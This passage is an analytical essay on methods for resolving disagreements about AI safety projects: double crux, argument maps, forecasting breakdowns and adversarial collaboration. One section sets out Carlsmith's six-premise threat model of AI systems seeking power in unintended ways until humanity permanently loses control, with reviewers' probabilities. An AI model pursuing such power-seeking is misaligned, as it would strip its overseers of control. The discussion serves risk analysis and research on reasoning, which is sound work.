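The method can also lead people away from a double crux. A utilitarian and someone who believes in absolute moral duties may both know that their disagreement about euthanasia comes down to ethical theory. Lewis observed that good philosophers in that position tend not to argue about ethical theory, because neither is likely to abandon a lifelong view in one conversation. They look instead for a less important point on which one of them might change their mind.

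Sabien thought this was about 85% the same as what CFAR taught, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. Another defender said that searching for a crux still helps when no single belief decides the matter, since a person with twelve reasons for ordering pizza can still pick the one that would shift the odds most. Lewis answered that this was sensible advice but no longer double crux, because it involved neither a deciding belief nor a shared one. By then both sides had accepted much of the same practical advice, and a good part of their remaining disagreement was about what to call it.

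### Lopsided webs and the moon

They did disagree about how people's beliefs are arranged. Sabien accepted that a careful thinker might hold a view for many reasons of similar weight. But he thought that most people, most of the time, come to a view fairly suddenly for one main reason, then gather others because a list of twenty reasons sounds better than a list of one. Such a view appears to have many supporting reasons but depends mostly on one. Sabien noted that people who reason very carefully should therefore get less out of the technique.

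Tyre argued that even a careful thinker with many reasons for a belief can have a crux. For example, Tyre has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he found out that he was on the moon, these reasons would all still be true, but they would no longer matter, because they support his conclusion only if he assumes he is on Earth. Tyre thought that many stubborn disagreements work this way, with two people accepting the same evidence but disagreeing about which of it is relevant.

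In one of his examples, lightly fictionalised, a person thinks that cutting carbon emissions is unimportant. A friend presents evidence that global warming will be terrible, and the person agrees. They expect warming to be so bad that only geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) can deal with it, so they see no point in anything less. More evidence about the damage would only strengthen their view. People who disagree about whether partial progress on alignment is worth having could easily misunderstand each other in the same way.

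In another case, which Tyre said came from a real conversation, two people arguing about open borders discovered that one of them expected open borders to increase migration very little. They settled that question with published statistics and a rough calculation. These cases show that hidden cruxes exist, but not how common they are, and Tyre admitted that they might seem frequent to him only because he was looking for them.

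He also agreed with much of Lewis's criticism, including the point about lopsided cruxes, and said that people can make progress with a crux that only one of them holds. Most of the complete resolutions he could remember were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. He wasn't convinced that double crux was the best framework, and more often used a one-sided approach, trying to understand the other person's intuitions without asking them to follow any procedure. He thought most of the value came from individual habits, such as asking "what would change my mind?" during a normal conversation.

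Sabien defended the full procedure partly as a teaching device. Telling people directly to be curious and collaborative didn't work, but they became more so without trying when he told them to look for cruxes. He also thought it unfair to compare people who had taken an afternoon's class with philosophers who had practised for thousands of hours. He wanted a technique that an instructor could explain in an hour at most, that people could practise in another hour, and that would give at least a third of them a small part of the philosophers' skill.

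CFAR's staff also had a narrower use in mind than some critics assumed. A staff member posting as Dan listed six disagreements for which double crux should work especially well, including two founders deciding whether to concentrate on improving their product and two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party. In most of the six, the people want roughly the same thing, have to choose what to do, and already know much of the relevant information. A dispute about an AI safety project usually meets the first two conditions but often fails the third. A reader of Sabien's handbook chapter described trying double crux with several other people on a subject none of them had studied, and compared it to judging a surgeon's work without medical training. The reader thought the group should have been learning about the subject instead of searching their own beliefs for something to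 test.

### Can agreeing on a crux make things worse?

In Lewis's experience, well-informed people who disagree usually agree on which considerations are relevant, and even on which way each one points, but differ about how much weight each deserves. If so, he argued, someone who discovers that their view on a contested question depends on one belief should worry that they have given it far too much weight. They should ask whether experts also regard that belief as decisive, but double crux instead encourages two people to congratulate each other on finding it and then investigate it further.

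Nadia and Tom could make this mistake. Suppose they agree that the grant depends on where the graduates work, and the survey finds that only 5% went into capabilities. Both now support the grant more confidently. But perhaps the programme's main effect is on the people it rejects, some of whom give up on safety. Neither had thought of that, and they are less likely to think of it now that they agree and have a survey result to support their view.

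Another participant, who had watched people use the technique, noticed a small effect in the opposite direction. People tended to start with a single, simple position and to describe a more complicated set of reasons once they began looking for cruxes. Neither side had data, but researchers could collect some by asking people to list and weigh their reasons before and after a session, then checking whether the weights had moved towards or away from those of experts.

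Lewis was also concerned that the replies he received disagreed about the number of cruxes. Sabien said there was surprisingly often one, whereas Dan said a typical belief had many, any one of which could overturn it. A person who expects one crux can stop searching after finding it, but a person who expects several should keep going.

### CFAR's numbers

The best data come from a questionnaire that CFAR gave out at the end of its double crux classes. Participants paired off, chose something they disagreed about, and tried the technique for about 20 minutes while staff walked around helping. Dan reported that 49% of the 124 people who answered said yes, they had found a double crux. The other options were "no", "sort of" and "almost". People who said yes rated the value of the conversation 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 for the rest.

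Sabien had said he would value the technique highly if people could find a double crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, value it somewhat less at 25% to 40%, and be inclined to give up on it at 10% to 25%. The 49% falls in the highest of these ranges, but with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 58%, and the real margin of error is wider because the answers came from pairs.

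The larger problem is that nobody checked the cruxes. A belief is a double crux only if learning whether it is true changes both people's views, and few pairs can have learned that within 20 minutes. Tom would have ticked "yes" before he tried imagining 30%. If half of the reported double cruxes would have failed a test like that, the true rate would be about a quarter, which is around where Sabien would start to lose interest. Partners should also agree on whether they found a double crux, so the number of people who said yes should be even, but it was 61. Unless a form was missing or someone worked in a group of three, at least one person reported a shared crux that their partner did not.

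CFAR asked participants to find an interesting disagreement on the spot, so they could avoid subjects that looked hopeless. They had also chosen to attend and had just taken a class on the technique. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often two researchers with a long-standing dispute over an AI safety project would find a double crux.

The difference in ratings is modest, and one possible explanation is that some pairs simply had a better topic. Dan's figures are detailed enough to check this. People also rated how easily they had found an interesting disagreement, and simple subtraction gives the average for each of four groups:

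| | Found a double crux | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Found a disagreement easily | 8.35 (43 people) | 7.93 (43 people) |
| Had more difficulty | 7.44 (18 people) | 6.76 (20 people) |

People who found a double crux gave higher ratings in both rows, by about 0.4 and 0.7 points, so an easy start doesn't explain the difference. But the ratings differed more by whether people had an easy start than by whether they found a double crux. The table also can't show causation, because two people who get on well may be more likely both to enjoy the conversation and to decide they have found a crux. Nobody used the same scale to rate an ordinary 20-minute conversation, so there is nothing to compare 7.56 with. People who fail to find a double crux may still have a better discussion than they otherwise would, or workshop participants may give any pleasant chat a 7.56.

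### Looking for a controlled test

CFAR once made an informal comparison at a workshop. Tyre and a colleague, Lauren Lee, taught half of the participants double crux in the usual way, while Sabien talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. According to Sabien, the double crux half did noticeably better when the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements.

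Sabien himself pointed out a confound: only the double crux half had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions or observations. That step might account for the whole difference, and people can do it without looking for a shared crux. The halves also had different teachers, and Sabien gave no numbers and didn't say who had judged the conversations. The comparison is some evidence against Lewis's view that good manners are enough, but it isn't evidence that searching for cruxes in particular helps.

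Sabien's main evidence was CFAR's experience teaching the technique. CFAR had taught it to several hundred people at workshops, and to more than a thousand including short courses, and had kept it while dropping other classes that didn't seem useful. Lewis compared this evidence to the sincere testimony of chiropractors and their patients. He pointed out that the instructors had designed the technique, CFAR's income depended on people liking it, and participants had paid to attend and enjoyed the company. He declined an offer to try it with an instructor because he thought a good experience of his own shouldn't persuade him when hundreds of favourable reports had not.

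Public examples might have helped, but they are scarce. People speak more freely in private, and they often don't want strangers to hear them discuss the beliefs that would change their minds. One well-known double crux had an audience, and one of its participants, the writer Sarah Constantin, published a summary. One spectator said that most of their understanding of the technique came from watching it, not from any written explanation. Lewis read the summary but struggled to find a double crux in it.

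*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposed an experiment on people who had never heard of double crux, with the procedure and statistical analysis set out in advance for readers to criticise. Sabien's handbook chapter says that the method has yet to be formally studied, and no controlled test on people seems to have appeared by the end of 2026.

*Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduced a chatbot, released in January 2024, that used a GPT model to facilitate double crux between two people on Slack or Discord. Its developers recommended it for people building something together, such as colleagues who disagreed about their organisation's goals. They did not recommend it for personal values or for deeply technical or highly abstract subjects, and that excludes many arguments about AI safety. They released it to collect feedback but published no measure of how well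 it worked, and they shut down the hosted version in May 2025.

Two papers from 2026 use AI models on both sides of the disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares two ways for a pair of AI consultants to argue about a question. In its version of debate, each consultant has to defend its first answer to the end. In the alternative, both try to find the correct answer, and at each turn a consultant names a crux, updates its probabilities and decides whether to switch. This comparison has a similar weakness to CFAR's split class, because the second pair are both looking for cruxes and free to concede. To separate the effect of looking for cruxes from the effect of being free to concede, researchers would need a third pair that could concede but wasn't told to look for a crux.

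*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a single model write both sides of a disagreement. Its prompt describes two forecasters, one of whom gives an event a high probability and the other a low one. The model scripts three or four increasingly specific exchanges between them, then identifies the factual questions on which they actually disagree. It must phrase each question neutrally and give it two contradictory answers. This takes minutes, whereas Tyre would set aside an afternoon, and it avoids upsetting anyone. But the forecasters are imaginary, and they disagree about a probability, not about whether a project does good. If Nadia and Tom used such a list, they would still have to ask whether the answer to each question would change their view of the grant.

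## Argument maps: laying out the premises behind a verdict

In a double crux conversation, people have to remember their own reasons while listening to someone else's. An argument map puts the reasons on paper, so both people, or a reader years later, can challenge them one at a time.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument-mapping conventions taught to students at Princeton University. The conclusion goes at the top. Reasons go below it under a bracket labelled "because", and objections under one labelled "however". Each claim can have its own reasons and objections, so the map branches downwards. Unstated claims that the argument depends on get a dashed border.

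A single reason often consists of several claims. The mapper groups claims if none of them supports the conclusion without the others, and separates them if each would support it alone. For example, "Ravi is a member" and "members get in free" belong in one group, because neither alone supports the conclusion that Ravi will get into a museum free. "The museum is free for everyone today" is a separate reason. Refuting one claim in a group defeats that whole reason but doesn't affect separate reasons.

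### A map of one project

Lena and Omar are arguing about a proposed law that would make AI companies publish every serious failure of their systems. (The dispute and its numbers are invented.) Lena thinks the law would do good and Omar thinks it would do harm. The conclusion at the top of their map is that the law would lower the risk of a catastrophe.

- Because (A1) companies would report failures they would otherwise have hidden, and (A2) other companies would then fix the same faults.
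- Because (B1) the reports would show a regulator which companies to inspect, and (B2) the regulator would have enough staff to inspect them.
- However, (C1) companies would look less hard for failures if they had to publish what they found, and (C2) nobody else would find the most dangerous faults in time.

Lena and Omar agree that group A is worth +3 if both its claims are true, group B +1 and group C −5. They also agree on every claim except C1. Lena rejects C1, so group C, the objection, scores 0 and her total is +4. Omar accepts C1, so his total is −1. To find the cruxes, they change one answer at a time and recalculate the totals.

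| Claim | If Lena changed her mind about it | If Omar changed his |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | +1, still supports the law | −4, still opposes it |
| B1 or B2 | +3, still supports | −2, still opposes |
| C1 | −1, would oppose | +4, would support |
| C2 | +4, no change | +4, would support |

C1 is a double crux. C2 is a crux only for Omar, because Lena already thinks the objection fails. The claims in groups A and B are considerations for both, so debating the regulator's staffing would not change either person's verdict.

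They couldn't have learned this from the diagram alone. If the objection were worth −3, Omar would support the law too, even though every box and bracket would be the same. A map without weights only lists possible cruxes.

A branching map also hides connections between branches. If companies look less hard for failures, they will have fewer to report, so anyone who accepts C1 should be less sure of A1. The mapper needs a network to show this connection, because in a network one claim can affect several others.

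### Cottier and Shah's diagram

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a network of this kind to help researchers find where they disagreed. Its boxes include disputed hypotheses, research approaches and ways that AI might cause a disaster. Arrows, many marked "yes", "no" or "defer", lead from the hypotheses to whatever they support. An arrow means that one thing is evidence for another, not that it logically implies it.

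One box contains the question whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Cottier and Shah called this a strong crux for people who want something close to a mathematical proof that an AI is safe. If AGI is a collection of narrower services instead, developers may be able to correct mistakes as they go. Another box covers whether existing machine-learning methods can reach human-level ability. If they can't, a lot of safety research on current systems may be irrelevant.

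But irrelevant research isn't necessarily harmful. The diagram could help someone choose between approaches, but it was little help in judging whether an approach would backfire. It also left out most of the beliefs that such a judgment would depend on. A commenter pointed out that it covered accidents but not misuse, and that it had no box for whether AI researchers would be careful by default. It also had no place for Ngo's question about terrorists and states.

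Another reader asked why one of the arrows was there. The reply was that after a few months, nobody could be certain of the original reason, and that an alternative link the reader had suggested was too weak to include given the diagram's "clutter budget". Other people can't argue with an arrow unless the mapper writes down the reason for it.

### Trying to turn the diagram into numbers

In 2021 Manheim, Englander and colleagues began publishing a much larger version as part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project. They wanted to attach probabilities to the boxes so that software could calculate how likely each kind of catastrophe was. In their model, for instance, whether advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it tries to redesign itself. That affects how suddenly its abilities grow, which affects the chance of a disaster.

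A finished model of this kind could estimate whether a project helps or harms, if someone ran it once with the project and once without. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes a first version of the software that can accept probability estimates. The report also covers whether and how different kinds of safety research could make AI safer, but the estimate would have to include the harm a project could do as well. To represent Habryka's complaint about RLHF, for example, the model would need to include the possibility that safety research attracts investment, which then brings AGI sooner.

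Getting numbers for the map was harder than drawing it. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team first had to check whether experts used terms the same way, since two dates for "high-level machine intelligence" can't be compared if the experts define it differently. They planned to have experts sort cards with terms on them into piles and discuss their groupings, but had so far tried this only on themselves. They also wondered whether the conceptual map might prove more useful than any estimates. So MTAIR showed in detail which disputes depend on which others, but gave no numerical answer about any project.

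### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He reduced the argument to six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

1. Timelines: by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that outperform humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
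2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
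6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

On an argument map, all six premises would go in one group, because the argument fails if any of them is false. Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, though *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* notes that he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

Open Philanthropy then asked other people to fill in the same boxes. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers, along with the combined answers of 21 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts). The table shows the answers from three reviewers and the superforecasters. The second-to-last row is calculated by multiplication.

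| | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
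| Overall figure given | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's overall figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's. The table shows that they gave the same answers on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but Aschenbrenner's other three answers were lower by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9, which multiply to about ten. One of those three is hardly a forecast, because it depends on whether losing power to an AI would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner thought it might not be, because an AI that nobody had managed to correct would probably have values only slightly different from ours, and perhaps better ones.

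The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises were all true, which a reader couldn't tell from their 1% alone. They were more optimistic than he was about what happens after a dangerous system is in use, because they expected people to limit the damage.

Carlsmith's framework can show what a verdict on a project would depend on, though he wrote that he wasn't addressing which interventions would lower the risk. Suppose a line of research makes alignment easier but also brings advanced AI closer, so that his figure for timelines rises from 65% to 78%. If the research cuts his figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 32%, the total risk falls by 4% in relative terms. If it cuts that figure only to 34%, the total risk rises by 2%.

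The same is true for Aschenbrenner if the research changes his two figures in the same proportions, even though he thinks the danger is a tenth as large. If everything else stays fixed, whether the project helps or harms depends on how much it changes the probability of each premise, not on the starting probability. None of the reviewers had to estimate those changes, so we can't tell from their disagreement about risk whether they would disagree about the research.

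### Does multiplying premises force a low answer?

Multiplying the probabilities of ten premises at 80% each gives 11%, and a mapper who wants a lower number can always add another premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation, which uses Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into stages, and Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, without imagining how much he would have learned if Trump had survived the early ones.

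Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Critics doubt that people can estimate such probabilities well. They also say that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, and that a list of required steps often includes some that aren't required. Kokotajlo, who raised the fallacy in his review, gave an overall figure of 65%, although his own six answers multiply to 44%.

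Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the superforecasters' overall figure was also about five times the product of their answers. This is weaker evidence of a fallacy because the superforecasters' figures are medians, and the product of a group's median answers doesn't generally equal the median of its members' products.

Carlsmith accepted that the concern was real. But in a comment under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim as a single premise can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He added an appendix that stated the argument with fewer premises.

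In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive, so he would have turned the argument around. If there were ten, each with an 80% chance, multiplying those chances would put the chance of survival at 11%. Whether the premises lead to catastrophe or to survival can therefore affect the estimate as much as how many premises there are.

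*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is to list many separate routes to an outcome and overestimate each one. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs.

An extreme example of multiplication came from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They entered a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they took this to include physical work and use on a large scale. They listed ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

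| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
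| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't stop it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defended theirs by checking for two errors. They kept the steps general, without assuming any particular algorithm, to avoid missing alternative routes. They also made the probabilities properly conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and would also face a higher risk of war.

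Nobody can score the estimate until 2043, but the early steps look much more likely at the end of 2026 than they did in 2023. AI systems now solve open research problems, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Raising the first three steps to 95% each brings the total to about 9%, and raising them further adds little because the other seven steps multiply to only 10%.

The critics have a point here. If cheap AGI arrives in 2030, companies will have 13 years to build robots and power stations, with AI to help them, but they will have only one year if it arrives in 2042. Someone who raises the early probabilities should therefore raise several of the later ones too, which is easy to forget when filling in one box at a time. The chance of avoiding regulation might fall, though, since bills like the one Sanders and Casar introduced could cause delays.

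The same problem can distort a verdict on a project. Supporters often have to explain step by step how their project would help. If there are six steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding, the project has a 12% chance of working. A critic may describe the danger in one sentence and give it a 15% chance. If the benefit and the harm would be equally large, the project now looks harmful, but perhaps only because nobody divided the critic's story into steps. Mappers can guard against this by breaking down both sides in equal detail, and by asking for a direct estimate of each side's overall probability as a check.

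Risk modellers still disagree about whether it is more reliable to estimate a risk in parts or all at once. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* breaks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into scenarios, then estimates how often someone attempts each, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm it would do. A commenter guessed that asking security experts directly about the total damage would be more accurate. Krys, one of the modellers, replied that narrow questions had worked better with experts in their workshops. That experience is useful, but it doesn't show which method produces better forecasts.

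### Maps made by language models

Drawing these maps by hand takes experts a long time. Koçak and colleagues automated the work for their study of Lex Fridman's podcast. They released the study in December 2025 and had revised it by September 2026. The revised version covers guests on nearly all of the first 493 episodes.

Two language models worked separately on each task, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. They first summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI. From the summaries they extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, typically four to seven for each line of reasoning. They labelled every premise as one of five types:

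- a current or past fact;
- a forecast;
- a causal claim, about what leads to what;
- an evaluation, about what is good or bad;
- a definition.

They also added premises that the argument needed but the guest had not stated, like those in the dashed boxes on the Princeton maps. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such premise.

The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for claims that couldn't both be true. They called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on any other. For example, they found seven disagreements between the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the risks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. Three were roots: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage bad ones do, and whether the long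 history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four depended on the question about gradual progress.

On existential risk, 40% of the roots were causal, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about facts, 11% were about values and about 4% were about definitions. Facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments, so their share of the roots was only about half their share of the premises. On jobs, 48% of the roots were forecasts. On whether AI can replace human relationships, about a third of the roots were about values and roughly 8% were about definitions. Both shares were higher than the mix of premises would predict, but that debate had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

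A root may not be a crux. LeCun reached his conclusion by three separate routes, so if he came to expect sudden progress, four of his other disagreements with Yampolskiy might disappear, but he could still think the risks manageable for his remaining reasons. To find his cruxes, someone would have to ask him, or at least work out what would be left of his argument if each premise were removed in turn.

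To check the extraction, Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students map 30 of the summaries themselves and then review the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 lines of reasoning, and both found arguments that the models had missed. In June 2026, after improvements to the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the maps with summaries that language models had written, so they couldn't have caught mistakes in the summaries themselves. The second check also used the same 30 summaries as the first.

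The students didn't check the later steps, which produced the percentages. The main evidence for those steps is how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, both models found the same conflict 74% of the time and traced it to exactly the same claims 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. But models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The broad finding that people argue more about causes and forecasts than about values probably holds, but the gap between 40% and 26% could easily change with different models.

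Values are the hardest part of an argument to recover. Guests left 43% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with 5% of their forecasts. The models filled the gaps with premises that made each guest's position coherent, so some guests may appear to have better arguments than they did.

All of this concerns opinions about what AI will do, but researchers could use the same method on a dispute about a project, such as the thread in which Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF. Comment threads would have an advantage over podcasts, because participants answer each other and could correct the finished map.

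### Does mapping make people reason better?

The best evidence that mapping helps comes from the Princeton course, a 12-week seminar in which 105 first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers between 2013 and 2017. They worked in small groups in class, spent about five and a half hours a week on further maps, and received detailed comments. Cullen and colleagues compared them with 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted to join but couldn't get a place.

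Both groups took a logical reasoning test from the American law school admissions exam at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. In a smaller comparison, a grader marked 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from a lecture course on the same readings, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, though with so few essays the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

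These are large gains for one course, but the maps may not have caused all of them. The university's enrolment rules prevented random assignment. The comparison students also had no special training in analysing arguments, so the seminar might have worked as well with written outlines and the same amount of practice and feedback.

Earlier courses reported similar gains, but many had no comparison group. Most of them, including Tim van Gelder's at the University of Melbourne, used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues consider unreliable. When other researchers gave students both that test and the law school questions, the gain on the law school questions was only a third as large. Ricco (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning*, reviewed training in argument more generally and found that it is associated with better learning and writing.

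None of these studies measured whether mapping an argument changed anyone's verdict. A student can become much better at finding the premises of an essay on abortion without changing their view of abortion. Cullen and colleagues were already running laboratory experiments when they published their results, in which some people studied diagrams and others read the same arguments in prose. Researchers could adapt that design to AI safety by recruiting pairs of people who disagree about a project, giving half the pairs a map and the other half a written summary, and recording each person's verdict before and after. They could also ask each person to name the premise that divides the pair, and check whether pairs with maps named the same premise more often.

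## Adversarial collaboration: opponents designing a test together

Double crux and argument maps can show two people which claim divides them, but unlike an adversarial collaboration, they produce no new evidence about whether that claim is true. In such a collaboration, the opponents write down what each result of their joint study would mean before they run it, then publish the outcome together, including whatever they still dispute.

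The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method, but Edwin Locke had already done something similar with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether it matters if people take part in setting their own goals. They published their results in 1988. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented adversarial collaboration as a new alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies, though they conceded in *Erratum* (2001) that Locke's work came first. In 2003, according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), Kahneman lamented how bitter and unproductive scientific disagreements become when people conduct them without structure or standards.

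The 2001 protocol has eight steps:

1. Before attacking someone's work in print, consider proposing a joint study. If the differences are deep, ask a colleague whom both sides trust to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records all this.
3. If the sides dispute unpublished data, repeat that experiment as part of the study.
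4. Accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
5. Agree to write a joint article. If the sides still disagree, each adds its own discussion, within a length fixed in advance.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Set deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

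People in a double crux conversation also say what would change their minds, but they can quietly revise this when the answer arrives. In an adversarial collaboration, the arbiter has a written record of what they said. However, double crux looks for a belief that would change both people's verdicts, while opponents can run an experiment whenever they predict different results. They may both care about the result and still find that it changes neither verdict. So before they spend money on a test, they should imagine each possible result and ask whether it would change their verdicts, as they would with a crux.

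### The bank teller dispute

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had asked people about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge probability by how closely a person resembles a stereotype.

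Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error. When someone says "we invited friends and colleagues", they mean everyone in either group, and people might read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way. He predicted that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda "are bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman accepted this wording as a fair test but predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

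Each student estimated the number for only one description of Linda, so the error would appear as a higher average for the narrower category. In the first experiment, with about 108 students per group, they also estimated how many were high school teachers. The error appeared with both wordings, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig's follow-up removed the question about teachers, and the error disappeared with his wording but not with "and". Kahneman's follow-up added five unrelated categories, and the error returned.

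| Average estimate, out of 100 | One unrelated category | None | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Each follow-up favoured the person who had proposed it. Kahneman wrote that the other two experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, and that people think more carefully when they see a category on its own. Hertwig replied that the unrelated categories could create the error. Adding five of them had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but had hardly changed the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists".

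Both readings fit the table, but each man arrived at his after seeing it. Their recorded predictions were about wording, and nobody had foreseen that its effect would depend on the unrelated categories. The protocol can't prevent such reinterpretation, but it did lead them to say what would test their new explanations. Kahneman's, for example, implies that the error should return if people answer the single question while distracted.

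By the end they disagreed about less. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always rely on the stereotype. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They again found the error for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but they found no error for a second character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

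### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably towards the back of the brain.

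Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with three techniques, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. The theorists had agreed beforehand on the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each result. Neutral teams ran the study, although ARC-COGITATE's own project history, which has the same title, lists one of Tononi's allies among the heads of the recording sites.

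| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object. Only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | Some sites at the back stayed active. None of 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts. |
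| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither. An exploratory one gave the workspace theory some support. |

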